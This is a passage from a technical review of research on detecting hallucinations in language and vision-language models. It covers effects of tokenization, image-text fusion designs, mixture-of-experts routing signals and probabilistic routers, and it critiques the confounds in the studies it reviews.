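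Numbers may be an exception to the first-token pattern. If a model can predict the first three digits of 1330 but not the last, its uncertainty falls on the second token with GPT-4's tokenizer and on the fourth with a tokenizer that splits every digit. A detector that reads only the first token would miss it either way. No published experiment appears to have compared error detectors on numbers under different ways of splitting digits.

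### Languages that split into many tokens

Tokenizers trained mostly on English tend to split text in other languages into more tokens. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models were less accurate in languages with more tokens per byte. For Mistral 24B on questions about capitals, the entropy of the output distribution was 0.325 in English and 1.762 in Urdu, so a threshold chosen in English would flag far more answers in Urdu. Some of the extra flags would be justified, because the model makes more mistakes in Urdu.

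The detectors' ranking of answers was less affected by language. On the same questions, the four models' average accuracy was 66 percent lower in Urdu than in English, while the AUROC of a probe trained in each language was only 11 percent lower. Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors degrade much less than the models do. But comparing percentages understates the detector's loss, because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An 11 percent drop from 0.79 removes about 30 percent of the advantage over guessing.

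On multiple-choice humanities questions in Bengali, the detector lost about as much of its advantage over guessing as the model did. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.79 to about 0.62, which removed about 60 percent of its advantage over the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model's accuracy fell from 66 percent to about 42 percent, which removed about 58 percent of its advantage over the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

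A probe trained only on English transferred poorly. On the capitals questions, the average AUROC of a version that reads attention outputs fell from 0.80 in English to about 0.52 in Urdu. Training on all five languages raised the Urdu score to 0.67. The probes read the first generated token, which may be a whole name in English and a fragment in Urdu, but averaging over up to ten tokens made little difference in tests within one language. Languages also differ in script and in how much training text the model saw, so these results can't show how much of the loss is due to tokenization.

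Token counts can distort the measured error rate too. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) found more hallucinated tokens in Icelandic and Danish than in English and German, and lists tokenization as a possible confounder. For example, some evaluations might count an answer as hallucinated if a classifier flags any of its tokens. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of tokens at random, a correct answer has an 18 percent chance of a false flag when it is split into 20 tokens and a 33 percent chance when it is split into 40.

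### A controlled test is possible

No published study appears to compare error detectors across models that differ only in their tokenizer. The *TokSuite* models would make such a comparison fairly easy. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about 1 billion parameters with the same layout, data sources and starting values, each with a different existing tokenizer. They measured accuracy and how much it dropped with typing errors, unusual formatting and other changes to the text. The byte-level model was among the more robust, but its remaining errors may still be hard to detect.

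Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 100 gigabytes of text with the byte-level tokenizer and 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's. A fair test of detectors would need to account for that difference, perhaps by using the additional runs in which Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on the same amount of text. It would also need questions that models of this size sometimes get right, because they answer the option-letter tests at chance level, which leaves nothing for a detector to find.

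## How images and text are combined

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures, so it has to combine image information with text somewhere in the network, a step called *fusion*. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a blue orange, whose colour a model may confidently report as orange. This is a mistake of perception if the model never registered the blue, and a mistake of fusion if it registered the blue but answered from its general knowledge of oranges. The fusion design affects where in the network a probe could find each kind of mistake.

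### Three designs

In the most common design, a separately trained image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each one into a feature vector. A projector, which can be a single linear layer, converts these vectors to the length the text model uses. The text model then processes them like ordinary text tokens, usually with the question after them. LLaVA, an open research model, works this way.

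In a cross-attention design, certain layers let each text position draw on the image encoder's output, and the image features stay out of the token sequence. In Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, 8 of the 40 layers use cross-attention (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*).

In the definition Hoche and colleagues use, a native model trains a single transformer on images and text together from the start. It uses a linear map, rather than a separately trained encoder, to turn image patches into vectors.

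| Design | Where a mistake of seeing first shows | Where a mistake of joining first shows |
|---|---|---|
| Projected image tokens | Encoder output | Question tokens, once attention has brought image information to them |
| Cross-attention | Encoder output | Text tokens, after the first cross-attention layer |
| Native | Image tokens in the early shared layers | Question tokens, in the same layers or later |

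A probe on the encoder's output can detect that a picture is blurred or cluttered, but that output contains no information about the question. The same is true of image tokens that come before the question, because each token draws only on earlier ones. To detect that the model is about to ignore a detail, such as the colour blue, a probe has to read the question tokens or the answer. *Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* (2026) summarises earlier work on how visual information moves through the model. Early layers bring it to the text positions, middle layers combine it with the text, and late layers determine the answer. Errors in combining image and text should therefore be easiest to detect from the middle layers onwards.

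Researchers use the labels "early fusion" and "late fusion" inconsistently. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, call LLaVA late fusion, while Hoche and colleagues call it early fusion and reserve "late" for cross-attention.

### Probing eight models before they answer

*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of places to probe. It tests eight open models, with 2.2 to 12 billion parameters, on 10,000 image questions from six benchmarks. About two thirds are yes-or-no questions. GPT-4 compared each model's answer with the reference and labelled it as hallucinated or not. Its labels matched the consensus of three human annotators on 97 percent of a sample of 200.

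The probes read each model's internal values before it generated a word. They read one of three places: the encoder's output averaged over all patches, the last image token, or the last question token. Each probe was a small neural network that trained on 80 percent of the questions, and the other 20 percent served as the test. These are the AUROCs, with the two token scores taken from the text model's final layer except in the last column:

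| Model | Image encoder | Last image token | Last question token | Last question token, first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.674 | 0.596 | 0.935 | 0.717 |
| Molmo 7B | 0.683 | 0.687 | 0.919 | 0.768 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.787 | 0.668 | 0.915 | 0.861 |
| Phi-4 5.6B | 0.617 | 0.774 | 0.903 | 0.863 |
| LLaVA-Next 8B | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.903 | 0.500 |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 0.724 | 0.689 | 0.901 | 0.504 |
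| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.770 | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.862 |
| FastVLM 7B | 0.683 | 0.703 | 0.614 | 0.672 |
| Average | 0.694 | 0.685 | 0.873 | 0.718 |

At the question token, seven of the eight models score about 0.90 or higher. The differences among those seven mean little because each test set contains only about 100 to 300 hallucinations, so the standard error is 0.01 to 0.02.

Kogilathota and colleagues suggest that some models are "vision-centric", with errors that can be predicted from the encoder, while others are "fusion-centric", with errors that can be predicted only after image and text are combined. They present this as a hypothesis, and the results in their table give it little support. Qwen2.5-VL is their leading vision-centric example because it scores 0.787 at the encoder, but it scores 0.915 at the question token. The encoder isn't the best place to probe in any of the eight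 models.

The split doesn't match the fusion designs either. Of the eight models, only Llama 3.2 Vision uses cross-attention. The other seven project encoder features into the token sequence, and none is native in Hoche and colleagues' sense. Qwen2.5-VL and Llama have different designs, but both count as vision-centric. FastVLM and LLaVA-Next share a design, but one scores 0.61 at the question token and the other 0.90.

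Kogilathota and colleagues suggest that FastVLM may integrate images and text more weakly. A simpler possibility is that the probe read the wrong position, since FastVLM's question-token scores, between 0.61 and 0.67 at every layer tested, are close to those other models get at an image token. Llama's image-token score is also hard to interpret, because a cross-attention model has no image patches in its token sequence and Kogilathota and colleagues don't explain which position they used in place of the last patch.

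### How much the question gives away

The jump from 0.69 to 0.87 may reflect a signal that appears when image and text combine, or it may arise because the question token is the only one of the three places where a probe has access to the question. A probe could do fairly well just by recognising the kind of question, since some kinds are much harder than others. Across HALP's eight subject areas, the average hallucination rate ranges from 6 percent to 47 percent.

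Llama's cross-attention design makes it possible to check this. In the released model, the first cross-attention layer is layer 3, counting from zero, so no image information has reached the question token at the first layer. The probe already scores 0.862 there, which must come from the text alone. The score is only 0.034 higher at the final layer and 0.064 higher at the best layer tested, which is halfway up the model. Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4 also score 0.86 at the first layer, which is too early for much complex combining of image and text.

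LLaVA-Next and SmolVLM2 start at 0.50, probably because their prompts always end with the same token, whose initial vector carries no information about the question. By a quarter of the way through the layers, they reach 0.85 and 0.90.

The scores within subject areas also show that part of the overall score must come from telling subject areas apart. Averaged over the models, the question-token AUROC is below the overall 0.873 in all eight areas, ranging from 0.46 for questions about time and video to 0.86 for recognising attributes. The lowest score is very uncertain because that area has only 170 questions.

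Repeated images may also inflate the probes' scores. Of the 10,000 questions, 3,926 come from AMBER, a benchmark with only 1,004 images. Kogilathota and colleagues balanced the training and test sets by type of hallucination but don't mention keeping each image in only one set. An encoder probe could therefore learn which images tend to cause hallucinations.

HALP's main comparison also lacks confidence control, so it's unclear how much of the 0.90 requires a probe.

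In practice, the results are useful but less impressive than the AUROCs suggest. At its best threshold, the question-token probe on Molmo caught 80 percent of hallucinations, and 54 percent of its flags were correct. It flagged a little under a fifth of all questions. Kogilathota and colleagues chose the threshold on the same questions they used to report these results, so the probe would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

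### Where the signal peaks

HALP's best layer for the question token also varies. It is the final layer in Gemma 3, the middle layer in Molmo and Llama, and three quarters of the way up in Qwen2.5-VL, Phi-4, LLaVA-Next and SmolVLM2. These positions are approximate because HALP tested only five layers.

*CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) tested a linear probe at every layer of four models as they captioned photographs. The probe used the hidden state at the first token of each object mentioned, and human annotations showed whether the object was in the photograph. The probe worked best at a relative depth of 0.47 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.53 in Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.64 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.41 in Qwen3.5-9B. The deepest and shallowest peaks were both in Qwen models.

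Choosing a slightly wrong layer lowers a probe's score only a little, though. On photographs from COCO, a large annotated collection, the Qwen3-VL probe scored 0.898 at layer 4, 0.929 at layer 20 and 0.906 at the last layer, 36. Wang and Lai recommend scanning the layers of each new model on a small labelled set.

A detector can also use attention weights instead of hidden states. In *HALMES*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure how much attention each new token pays to the image, the prompt and the text so far, and how widely that attention is spread. A small network uses these measurements to predict whether the next object the model names will be a hallucination. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 on both Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B.

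On Qwen3.5-9B, the AUROC was 0.88. Hu and colleagues call its architecture "more native". It mixes ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less compute and keeps a running summary of earlier tokens. The result shows that the method still works on a hybrid model. The small drop could come from the attention layers, but the models also differ in their training and in the captions they write.

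These scores may partly reflect an object's position in the caption. Wang and Lai found that hallucinations made up about 3 to 8 percent of object mentions in the first third of a caption and 21 to 41 percent in the last third. This pattern is probably stronger in Hu and colleagues' data, because they dropped real objects that came after the first hallucinated one in a caption. A detector could then score well by estimating how far into the caption an object appears, and Hu and colleagues don't report a baseline that uses position alone. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that some detectors use token position as a shortcut. Those detectors relied less on the image and were less robust when hallucinations came early.

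Detectors also lose accuracy on models they weren't trained on. Hu and colleagues' detector fell to 0.80 when they trained it on InternVL3.5 and tested it on Qwen3-VL, and to 0.86 in the other direction. In both cases, it wrongly flagged about 34 percent of the normal passages. Some detectors can't be used on another model at all without retraining. In *FaithSCAN* (2026), for example, the underlying model's architecture determines how many inputs the detector has, how large they are, and where it reads them.

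### Confidence and sampling with images

Asking the model again whether an object is in the image is a strong baseline for any probe. Wang and Lai gave LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL each image without the caption and asked this question. The probability of "yes" separated real objects from hallucinated ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, without any training.

The two models' probabilities aren't comparable. To reject 35 percent of mentions, the threshold has to be 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5 but 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL. With probabilities this close to 1, rounding can make a threshold reject far more mentions than intended. In single precision, the standard 32-bit number format, 55 percent of Qwen3-VL's stored mentions on AMBER tied at a probability of exactly 1, and a threshold meant to reject half of all mentions rejected 91 percent. The difference in scale may come from training, as it often does in text-only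 models, so it isn't evidence about fusion.

When asked separately whether each hallucinated object was in the image, the models still answered "yes" for 38 to 56 percent of them. Hidden states help detect these confident errors. Among LLaVA-1.5's object mentions with similar "yes" probabilities, the probability alone gave AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.77, and adding a hidden-state score raised them to between 0.65 and 0.86. Because this comparison roughly controls for confidence, it is better evidence for probing than HALP's higher scores. Over all mentions, the gain was only 0.008 to 0.023, because most mentions aren't borderline.

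Sampling also works for image questions. Mann and colleagues drew ten answers per question from LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. Agreement among the answers correlated with correctness at 0.43, the highest of any signal they took from the models' outputs. Their hidden-state probes scored above 0.95 AUROC for two of the three models on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture.

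In the same tests, whether a model's attention focused on one region of the image or many had almost no correlation with correctness (0.001). This doesn't contradict Hu and colleagues' results, because their detector measures how much attention goes to the image in each layer and head, not how concentrated that attention is.

Hoche and colleagues compare a model's token probabilities with and without the image, then give more weight to the uncertainty of tokens that depend on the image. They tested this method on models of all three fusion designs, and it often outperformed ordinary token-level scores. Their other tests suggest that a model's use of the image depends on both its architecture and its training, so it is hard to attribute differences between released models to the fusion design.

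### Does the fusion design matter?

Mann and colleagues report a sharp difference between models that they attribute to fusion. They disabled the five hidden-state entries that a probe relied on most in LLaVA-1.5, and its accuracy at identifying objects fell by 8.3 percentage points. PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL lost at most one point even when about half of the entries in their most informative layer were disabled. If an important signal depends on a few entries, a small change to the model could damage both the answers and the detector.

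This explanation is doubtful because LLaVA-1.5 and PaliGemma both use a projector to feed image tokens into the text model. LLaVA-1.5's projector is a two-layer network and PaliGemma's is a single linear layer, so calling one late fusion and the other early fusion overstates the difference. The models also have different encoders, text models and training data.

Liu and colleagues looked for the source of object hallucinations in five models, including Llama 3.2 Vision. For 1,000 POPE questions per model, they added noise to the image information until the model was guessing, then restored one attention or feed-forward block at a time and measured how far the correct answer recovered. Blocks with a larger effect when the model had answered correctly form what they call the grounding pathway, and blocks with a larger effect when it had hallucinated form the hallucination pathway.

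All five models had both pathways. Grounding blocks were mostly in the middle and late layers, and hallucination blocks were concentrated in the early layers and near the two ends of the network. When Liu and colleagues weakened the hallucination blocks, hallucinations fell by 40 to 76 percent and accuracy fell by at most two points.

On questions where the model hallucinated, restoring a grounding block tended to push it towards the wrong answer, so these blocks were still active but supported the error. A detector that checks only whether the blocks that carry image information are active would miss this. It would have to read the information they carry.

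Liu and colleagues conclude that the two pathways come from training rather than from a particular architecture. The evidence for this is mixed. The broad placement of the blocks didn't differ significantly between models, but with only 26 to 48 relevant blocks in each, the test could easily miss a real difference. The models had little in common when compared layer by layer. Even the two sizes of InternVL3, which share a fusion design, were no more alike than unrelated models.

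One test did set Llama, the cross-attention model, apart. Liu and colleagues converted the hidden state after each layer into a provisional yes-or-no answer to see which layers moved the model towards the truth. In the four models with projected or directly inserted image tokens, the two pathways had clearly different effects on this answer. In Llama, the difference on hallucinated answers was small and not significant (p = 0.43). Liu and colleagues attribute this to the separate layers through which Llama receives image information. A detector that tracks provisional answers might therefore work less well with cross-attention, but the evidence comes from one model and 200 questions.

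No published experiment appears to change only the fusion design and measure how well detectors work. *Exploring Fusion Strategies for Multimodal Vision-Language Systems* (2025) joins the same two networks at different depths, but it uses a small classifier and compares accuracy. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) keeps the text model fixed and compares three ways of merging several image encoders, again by accuracy on hallucination benchmarks.

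A direct test would train the same encoder and text model on the same data twice, once with projected image tokens and once with cross-attention. It would compare detectors on questions that both versions get wrong about equally often, with no image appearing in both the training and test sets. It should also include a probe that uses only the question, which could be hard to outperform, judging by HALP's first-layer score for Llama.

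## Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network in a transformer layer with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small network called the *router* chooses a few experts to run. Models with such layers are called sparse, and models that use every parameter for every token are called dense. Google's Gemma 4 26B, for example, uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters per token, so it needs far less computation than a dense model of the same size. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) notes that every openly available model in the top fifty of LMArena, a public leaderboard, had mixture-of-experts layers.

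Each routing decision produces numbers that a dense model doesn't have. Some researchers use these numbers to detect errors, and others redesign the router to make the model's confidence more accurate. Both groups report large gains, but their tests don't make clear how much comes from routing.

### How the router chooses

Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, breaks routing into three steps. The router stores one learned vector e_i for each expert. It takes the dot product of each of these with the token's vector x, which gives one logit per expert. A softmax then turns the logits into weights that sum to 1:

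g_i = exp(x · e_i) / Σ_j exp(x · e_j)

Finally, the router keeps the K largest weights and sets the others to zero. The layer outputs the weighted sum of what the chosen experts produce:

y = Σ g_i E_i(x), over the K chosen experts

Suppose a layer has four experts with weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 for a token, and K is 2, so only the first two experts run. Many models rescale these two weights to sum to 1, which gives 0.625 and 0.375. Each mixture-of-experts layer has a separate selection for each token, so the tokens "Hart" and "ford" may go to different experts.

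### Signals that dense models lack

Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, define six signals that exist only in sparse models. The simplest is router entropy, which measures how evenly the router spreads its weights before it drops the small ones:

H = −Σ_i g_i ln g_i

The entropy of the weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 is 0.25 + 3 × 0.23 = 0.94 nats. Four weights of 0.25 have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, which is the maximum for four experts.

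Another signal is disagreement between the chosen experts. Fonseca and colleagues compare each pair of experts by the cosine similarity of their output vectors, and weight each pair by the router's weights. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. A related score measures how much each expert's outputs have varied over the answer so far.

The other three signals describe how the model has used its experts since the answer began. The detector adds up the weight each expert has received and divides by the total, which gives every expert a share s_i. Two summaries follow from the shares:

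effective number of experts = 1 / Σ_i s_i²

Gini impurity = 1 − Σ_i s_i²

If a token's routing shares across four experts are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective number of experts is 1.92 and the Gini impurity is 0.48. Four equal shares give 4 effective experts and an impurity of 0.75. Within one layer, the two measures always rank tokens in the same order, because both fall as the sum of the squared shares rises.

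The similarity score can mislead if the weights don't sum to 1 after the router drops the small ones, as is the case in Fonseca and colleagues' formula. Two experts with identical outputs get a score of 0.49 if each has a weight of 0.35. Two experts with unrelated outputs get a higher score, 0.53, if their weights are 0.7 and 0.2, because the formula also compares each expert with itself. A low score can therefore mean that the router spread its weight widely, even if the chosen experts agree.

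### Why routing might reveal missing knowledge

The argument for these signals starts from the difference between two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose two versions of a model fit the training data equally well. If both give Hartford and New Haven a probability of 0.5 each, their average prediction has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and so does each version's own prediction. If one version instead gives Hartford 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the average prediction and its entropy are unchanged. But each version's own entropy is now only 0.325 nats, and the other 0.368 nats come from disagreement between the versions.

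Statisticians call the part of uncertainty that comes from disagreement epistemic uncertainty. It reflects missing knowledge, so more data would reduce it. Measuring it properly takes many versions of a model, and researchers hope the experts inside one sparse model can replace those versions while using much less compute.

Research in computer vision provides some support for this. Fonseca and colleagues cite work by Pavlitska and colleagues (2025) on semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. In the models studied, disagreement between experts captured epistemic uncertainty, much as disagreement between separately trained models does. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that for language models the link is empirical and doesn't follow from the theory.

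Differences between experts' outputs are probably a less reliable sign of error than disagreement between separately trained models. Separately trained models all attempt the same task, while the experts in a layer learn to contribute different parts of one sum. Two experts may produce very different vectors for that reason alone.

The router also only selects which expert should process a token; it doesn't measure whether any expert has learned the answer. It could send a question about Connecticut's capital to one expert with a weight of 0.99 even if no part of the model has learned the capital's name. If two experts are interchangeable, the router may split its weight evenly between them on a question the model answers correctly.

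Training also affects these signals. Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, so developers usually add a load-balancing penalty for uneven use. A strong penalty could make the routing weights more even for both easy and hard questions. Experts may also specialise by subject or type of text, so the choice of experts would indicate the topic. That would help a detector when some topics have more errors than others, but the detector would fail on a new mix of topics.

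### InnerExpert

Fonseca and colleagues built a detector called InnerExpert, which combines the six signals with two that any transformer has, one from hidden states and one from attention. They tested it on Gemma 4 26B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token plus one that always runs, and on OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that uses 8 of 64. InnerExpert takes in 4,470 numbers per token from Gemma and 1,360 from OLMoE. Most of these are the shares of individual experts, which show in detail which experts the model used.

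The training data came from 2,318 questions about news from 2024 and 2025. Each model answered every question twice, once from memory and once with a supporting text in the prompt. GLM-5.1, another language model, then compared the answers with that text and marked any hallucinated passages. A classifier learned to predict these marks for each token. An answer's score is the highest score of any token in it.

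The five test sets were later news questions, from January to June 2026, and samples from four other question sets. The table gives AUROCs averaged over all five sets. InnerExpert's figures are for boosted decision trees, which had the highest average answer-level score of five types of classifier.

| Detector or signal | OLMoE, answers | OLMoE, tokens | Gemma, answers | Gemma, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
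| InnerExpert | 0.882 | 0.736 | 0.912 | 0.753 |
| HaluNet | 0.851 | – | 0.901 | – |
| Semantic Energy | 0.866 | – | 0.475 | – |
| Semantic entropy, early version | 0.770 | – | 0.584 | – |
| Hidden-state score | 0.817 | 0.605 | 0.722 | 0.551 |
| Router entropy | 0.565 | 0.574 | 0.327 | 0.446 |
| Expert similarity | 0.397 | 0.442 | 0.717 | 0.437 |
| Variety of experts' outputs | 0.693 | 0.640 | 0.722 | 0.466 |
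| Effective number of experts | 0.685 | 0.675 | 0.784 | 0.602 |
| Gini impurity of expert use | 0.599 | 0.561 | 0.824 | 0.626 |
| "Expert entropy" | 0.613 | 0.574 | 0.884 | 0.591 |

No single router signal works well on both models. "Expert entropy", which appears to be the entropy of the experts' shares, is the best router signal for whole answers on Gemma but one of the weaker ones on OLMoE. Router entropy is barely better than guessing on OLMoE. On Gemma its AUROC is 0.327, meaning router entropy was usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

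The most informative comparison is with HaluNet, a trained detector that uses token probabilities, entropies and hidden states but no router signals. Fonseca and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description, and on Gemma it scores within 0.011 of InnerExpert. HaluNet adds only 8 to 10 percent to generation time, whereas generation with InnerExpert takes about 2.5 times as long on Gemma and 3 times as long on OLMoE. Extracting the expert signals accounts for much of that extra time.

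HaluNet and InnerExpert differ in more than their use of router signals, so the gap between them doesn't measure what those signals add. Measuring their contribution would require training InnerExpert's classifier with and without the router signals. Fonseca and colleagues test each signal alone and all of them together, but not the two ordinary signals together without the router signals.

Semantic Energy is a sampling-based detector that replaces semantic entropy's measure of spread with an energy score, which can vary between questions even when all the samples agree. It does almost as well as InnerExpert on OLMoE but slightly worse than guessing on Gemma. Both models are sparse, so sparsity alone can't explain the difference. They differ in size, tuning, error rate and answer length, any of which could be responsible.

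A usable detector needs a good threshold as well as good ranking, and InnerExpert's thresholds did not transfer well. For whole answers on Gemma, the boosted trees have the highest AUROC of any method, but their average F1 score is 0.553, lower than the 0.684 that would result from flagging every answer. A small neural network trained on the same features has a much higher F1 of 0.849 and an AUROC of 0.896, so it would be the safer choice in practice.

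### What the detector may have learned

The biggest problem with the experiment is that a detector could do well just by recognising whether the prompt had contained a supporting text. In the training data, GLM-5.1 labelled 99.7 percent of OLMoE's answers from memory as hallucinated, compared with 66.2 percent of its answers with a supporting text. For Gemma, the rates were 85.4 and 13.3 percent.

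The label counts show how well. Of Gemma's hallucinated training answers, 86.5 percent were answers from memory, compared with 14.4 percent of the correct ones. A detector that knew nothing else, and gave every answer from memory the same high score, would have an AUROC of

0.5 + (0.865 − 0.144) / 2 = 0.86

The same calculation gives 0.80 for OLMoE. These figures are for the training data, but the dataset statistics list equal numbers of the two kinds of answer in the test sets, apart from one missing answer. According to the main text, however, three of the five sets contain only answers from memory. InnerExpert's 0.912 and 0.882 look much less impressive compared with 0.86 and 0.80 than with 0.5.

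InnerExpert's features could reveal information about the prompt, even though it doesn't use the prompt directly. One feature depends on how much each token attends to itself, which may fall when the prompt includes a long supporting text, because tokens can attend to that text too.

Answer length is another clue. In Fonseca and colleagues' printed examples, Gemma answers "19%" or "Queen Mary 2" when it has a supporting text and writes full sentences when it doesn't. Several features depend on length. A three-token answer can use at most 24 of Gemma's 128 routed experts in any layer, while a long enough one can use them all, so the effective number of experts tends to rise as the answer gets longer. Longer answers also have more chances to contain one high-scoring token. Fonseca and colleagues report no baseline that uses length alone.

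One of the baselines compared with InnerExpert suggests that the form of the answers matters a lot. Perplexity has an average AUROC of 0.172 on OLMoE, so the hallucinated answers were usually more predictable than the correct ones. Reversing the score would raise the average to 0.828. On two of the five test sets, NQ-Open and TruthfulQA, the reversed score would be 0.949 and 0.887, higher than InnerExpert's 0.926 and 0.825. Wordy answers may have low perplexity because they contain many easily predicted tokens. Each of these two sets has only 19 correct OLMoE answers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

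The labels also add some noise. One person judged 200 of the answers without seeing GLM-5.1's labels and agreed with 86.5 percent of them. In most of the disagreements, GLM-5.1 had marked an answer as hallucinated that the person accepted. Fonseca and colleagues give the example of a question about which director won an award. Gemma correctly answered "Greta Gerwig", but GLM-5.1 marked the answer as hallucinated. The supporting text referred to her only as "the 'Barbie' director".

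The token-level scores are lower but may be more useful. Snel and Oh found that output probabilities provide almost no information about the later tokens of a hallucinated passage, and on Gemma output entropy reaches only 0.541 over all tokens. InnerExpert's 0.753 is a clear improvement, perhaps because its features carry forward information from earlier tokens. Those features also carry forward information about length and whether a supporting text is present.

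A fairer test would score only answers from memory. That would be possible with Gemma, which got 338 of its 2,318 training answers right without help, but not with OLMoE, which got 6 right.

### Comparing sparse and dense models

The 80-model study by Tao and colleagues offers the closest comparison for judging whether ordinary methods detect errors more easily in sparse models than in dense ones. It includes two Qwen3 models of similar total size and training. Qwen3-30B-A3B is sparse and uses about 3 billion parameters per token, while Qwen3-32B is dense. The sparse model answered 66.2 percent of the questions correctly and the dense one 69.7 percent.

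| Confidence score | ECE, sparse | ECE, dense | AUROC, sparse | AUROC, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.264 | 0.228 | 0.733 | 0.689 |
| Token probability | 0.269 | 0.149 | 0.733 | 0.688 |
| Hedged wording | 0.243 | 0.218 | 0.748 | 0.705 |
| Agreement with ten samples | 0.155 | 0.082 | 0.789 | 0.817 |
| Size of the majority among samples | 0.174 | 0.101 | 0.757 | 0.783 |

In Tao and colleagues' detailed results, shown here, the dense model has a lower ECE than the sparse model on all five scores, which means it is better calibrated. Yet they write that the sparse model is better calibrated when they judge confidence by hedged wording, and they suggest that sparse models may estimate uncertainty better in general.

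The sparse model ranks its errors better by 0.043 to 0.045 on the three scores that need only one answer, while the dense model does better on the two that need multiple samples. On a test this large, these gaps are probably not due to chance. They could still come from details of training, which a comparison of only two models can't rule out.

The sparse model achieves similar detection scores to Qwen3-32B with far less computation, because it uses about a tenth as many parameters per token. It also has a higher AUROC on all five scores than the dense Qwen3-14B, which is closer to it in accuracy at 63.2 percent. Someone with limited computing power would have reason to prefer the sparse model, although the table doesn't show that sparse layers themselves make errors easier to find.

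Sparse models might also respond differently to random sampling. If a small change in the text sends later tokens to different experts, the effect of each random choice could grow as the answer continues. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, tested this with 240 short arithmetic problems, at temperatures from 0 to 1:

| Model | Type | Instruction tuning | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, temperature 1 |
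|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-7B | Sparse | No | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Sparse | Yes | 30.4% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dense | Yes | 11.7% | 12.1% |

Mixtral's accuracy hardly changes, which is good evidence that sparse layers don't have to make a model fragile under sampling. Grover also concludes that instruction tuning determines whether accuracy drops. The evidence for that is weak, because OLMoE is the only model without instruction tuning, so there is no untuned dense model to compare it with. OLMoE's drop is also only about five problems out of 240.

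The study provides little evidence about sampling-based detectors, which use variation in a model's answers to the same problem. Grover measures consistency by how much overall accuracy varies between runs, but a model could get 30 percent right in every run and still give different answers to many individual problems.

### Making the routing probabilistic

An ordinary router makes the same choice every time it sees the same input. Li and Wicker designed routers that treat the choice as uncertain. In their main version, a small added network reads the token's vector and produces a correction to the router's logits, plus a description of how uncertain each logit is and how the uncertainties are related. The router then draws random logits:

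l = l₀ + Δ(x) + L(x)ε

Here l₀ is the original router's logits, Δ(x) is the correction, ε is random noise, and L(x) sets the size of the noise and how it correlates across experts. The router draws 35 sets of logits, converts each into weights, averages the weights and picks the top K experts from the average. Averaging before picking limits the extra computation, because the model still runs only K experts.

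During training, a penalty keeps the new distribution close to a standard one centred on the original logits. This applies variational inference, which replaces a distribution that is too hard to compute with the closest member of a simpler family.

A version that needs less computation learns a temperature for each token, divides the original logits by it, and draws K experts at random according to the resulting weights.

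Li and Wicker first fine-tuned three sparse models on multiple-choice questions. They then froze them and trained only the added networks, in the ten layers where routing was most sensitive to noise. These are the results on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions:

| Model | ECE, ordinary router | ECE, random logits | ECE, learned temperature | Accuracy, ordinary router | Accuracy, random logits |
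|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3B | 0.252 | 0.015 | 0.052 | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.127 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 80.4% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.060 | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) on Granite falls by 94 percent, to 0.015, with almost no loss of accuracy. That is about as low as the test could show. With 500 test questions, even a perfectly calibrated model with 74 percent accuracy would have an average ECE of about 0.016 by chance if all its answers fell into a single confidence group. The reduction is smaller for DeepSeek on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, where ECE falls from 0.237 to 0.146.

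It's less clear that the randomness is responsible for the improvement, because the added network also learns the correction Δ(x) from another ten rounds of training on labelled questions. Li and Wicker attribute the improvement strictly to probabilistic routing, since everything else stayed frozen. But they don't include a router with the correction and no noise, which would show how much the randomness contributes.

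They also leave out ordinary temperature scaling of the model's output. Their "temperature scaling" baseline applies a fixed temperature to the *router* instead. Until someone makes the direct comparison, an engineer who only wants a lower ECE should probably try output temperature scaling first, which has only one parameter.

### Spotting unfamiliar questions

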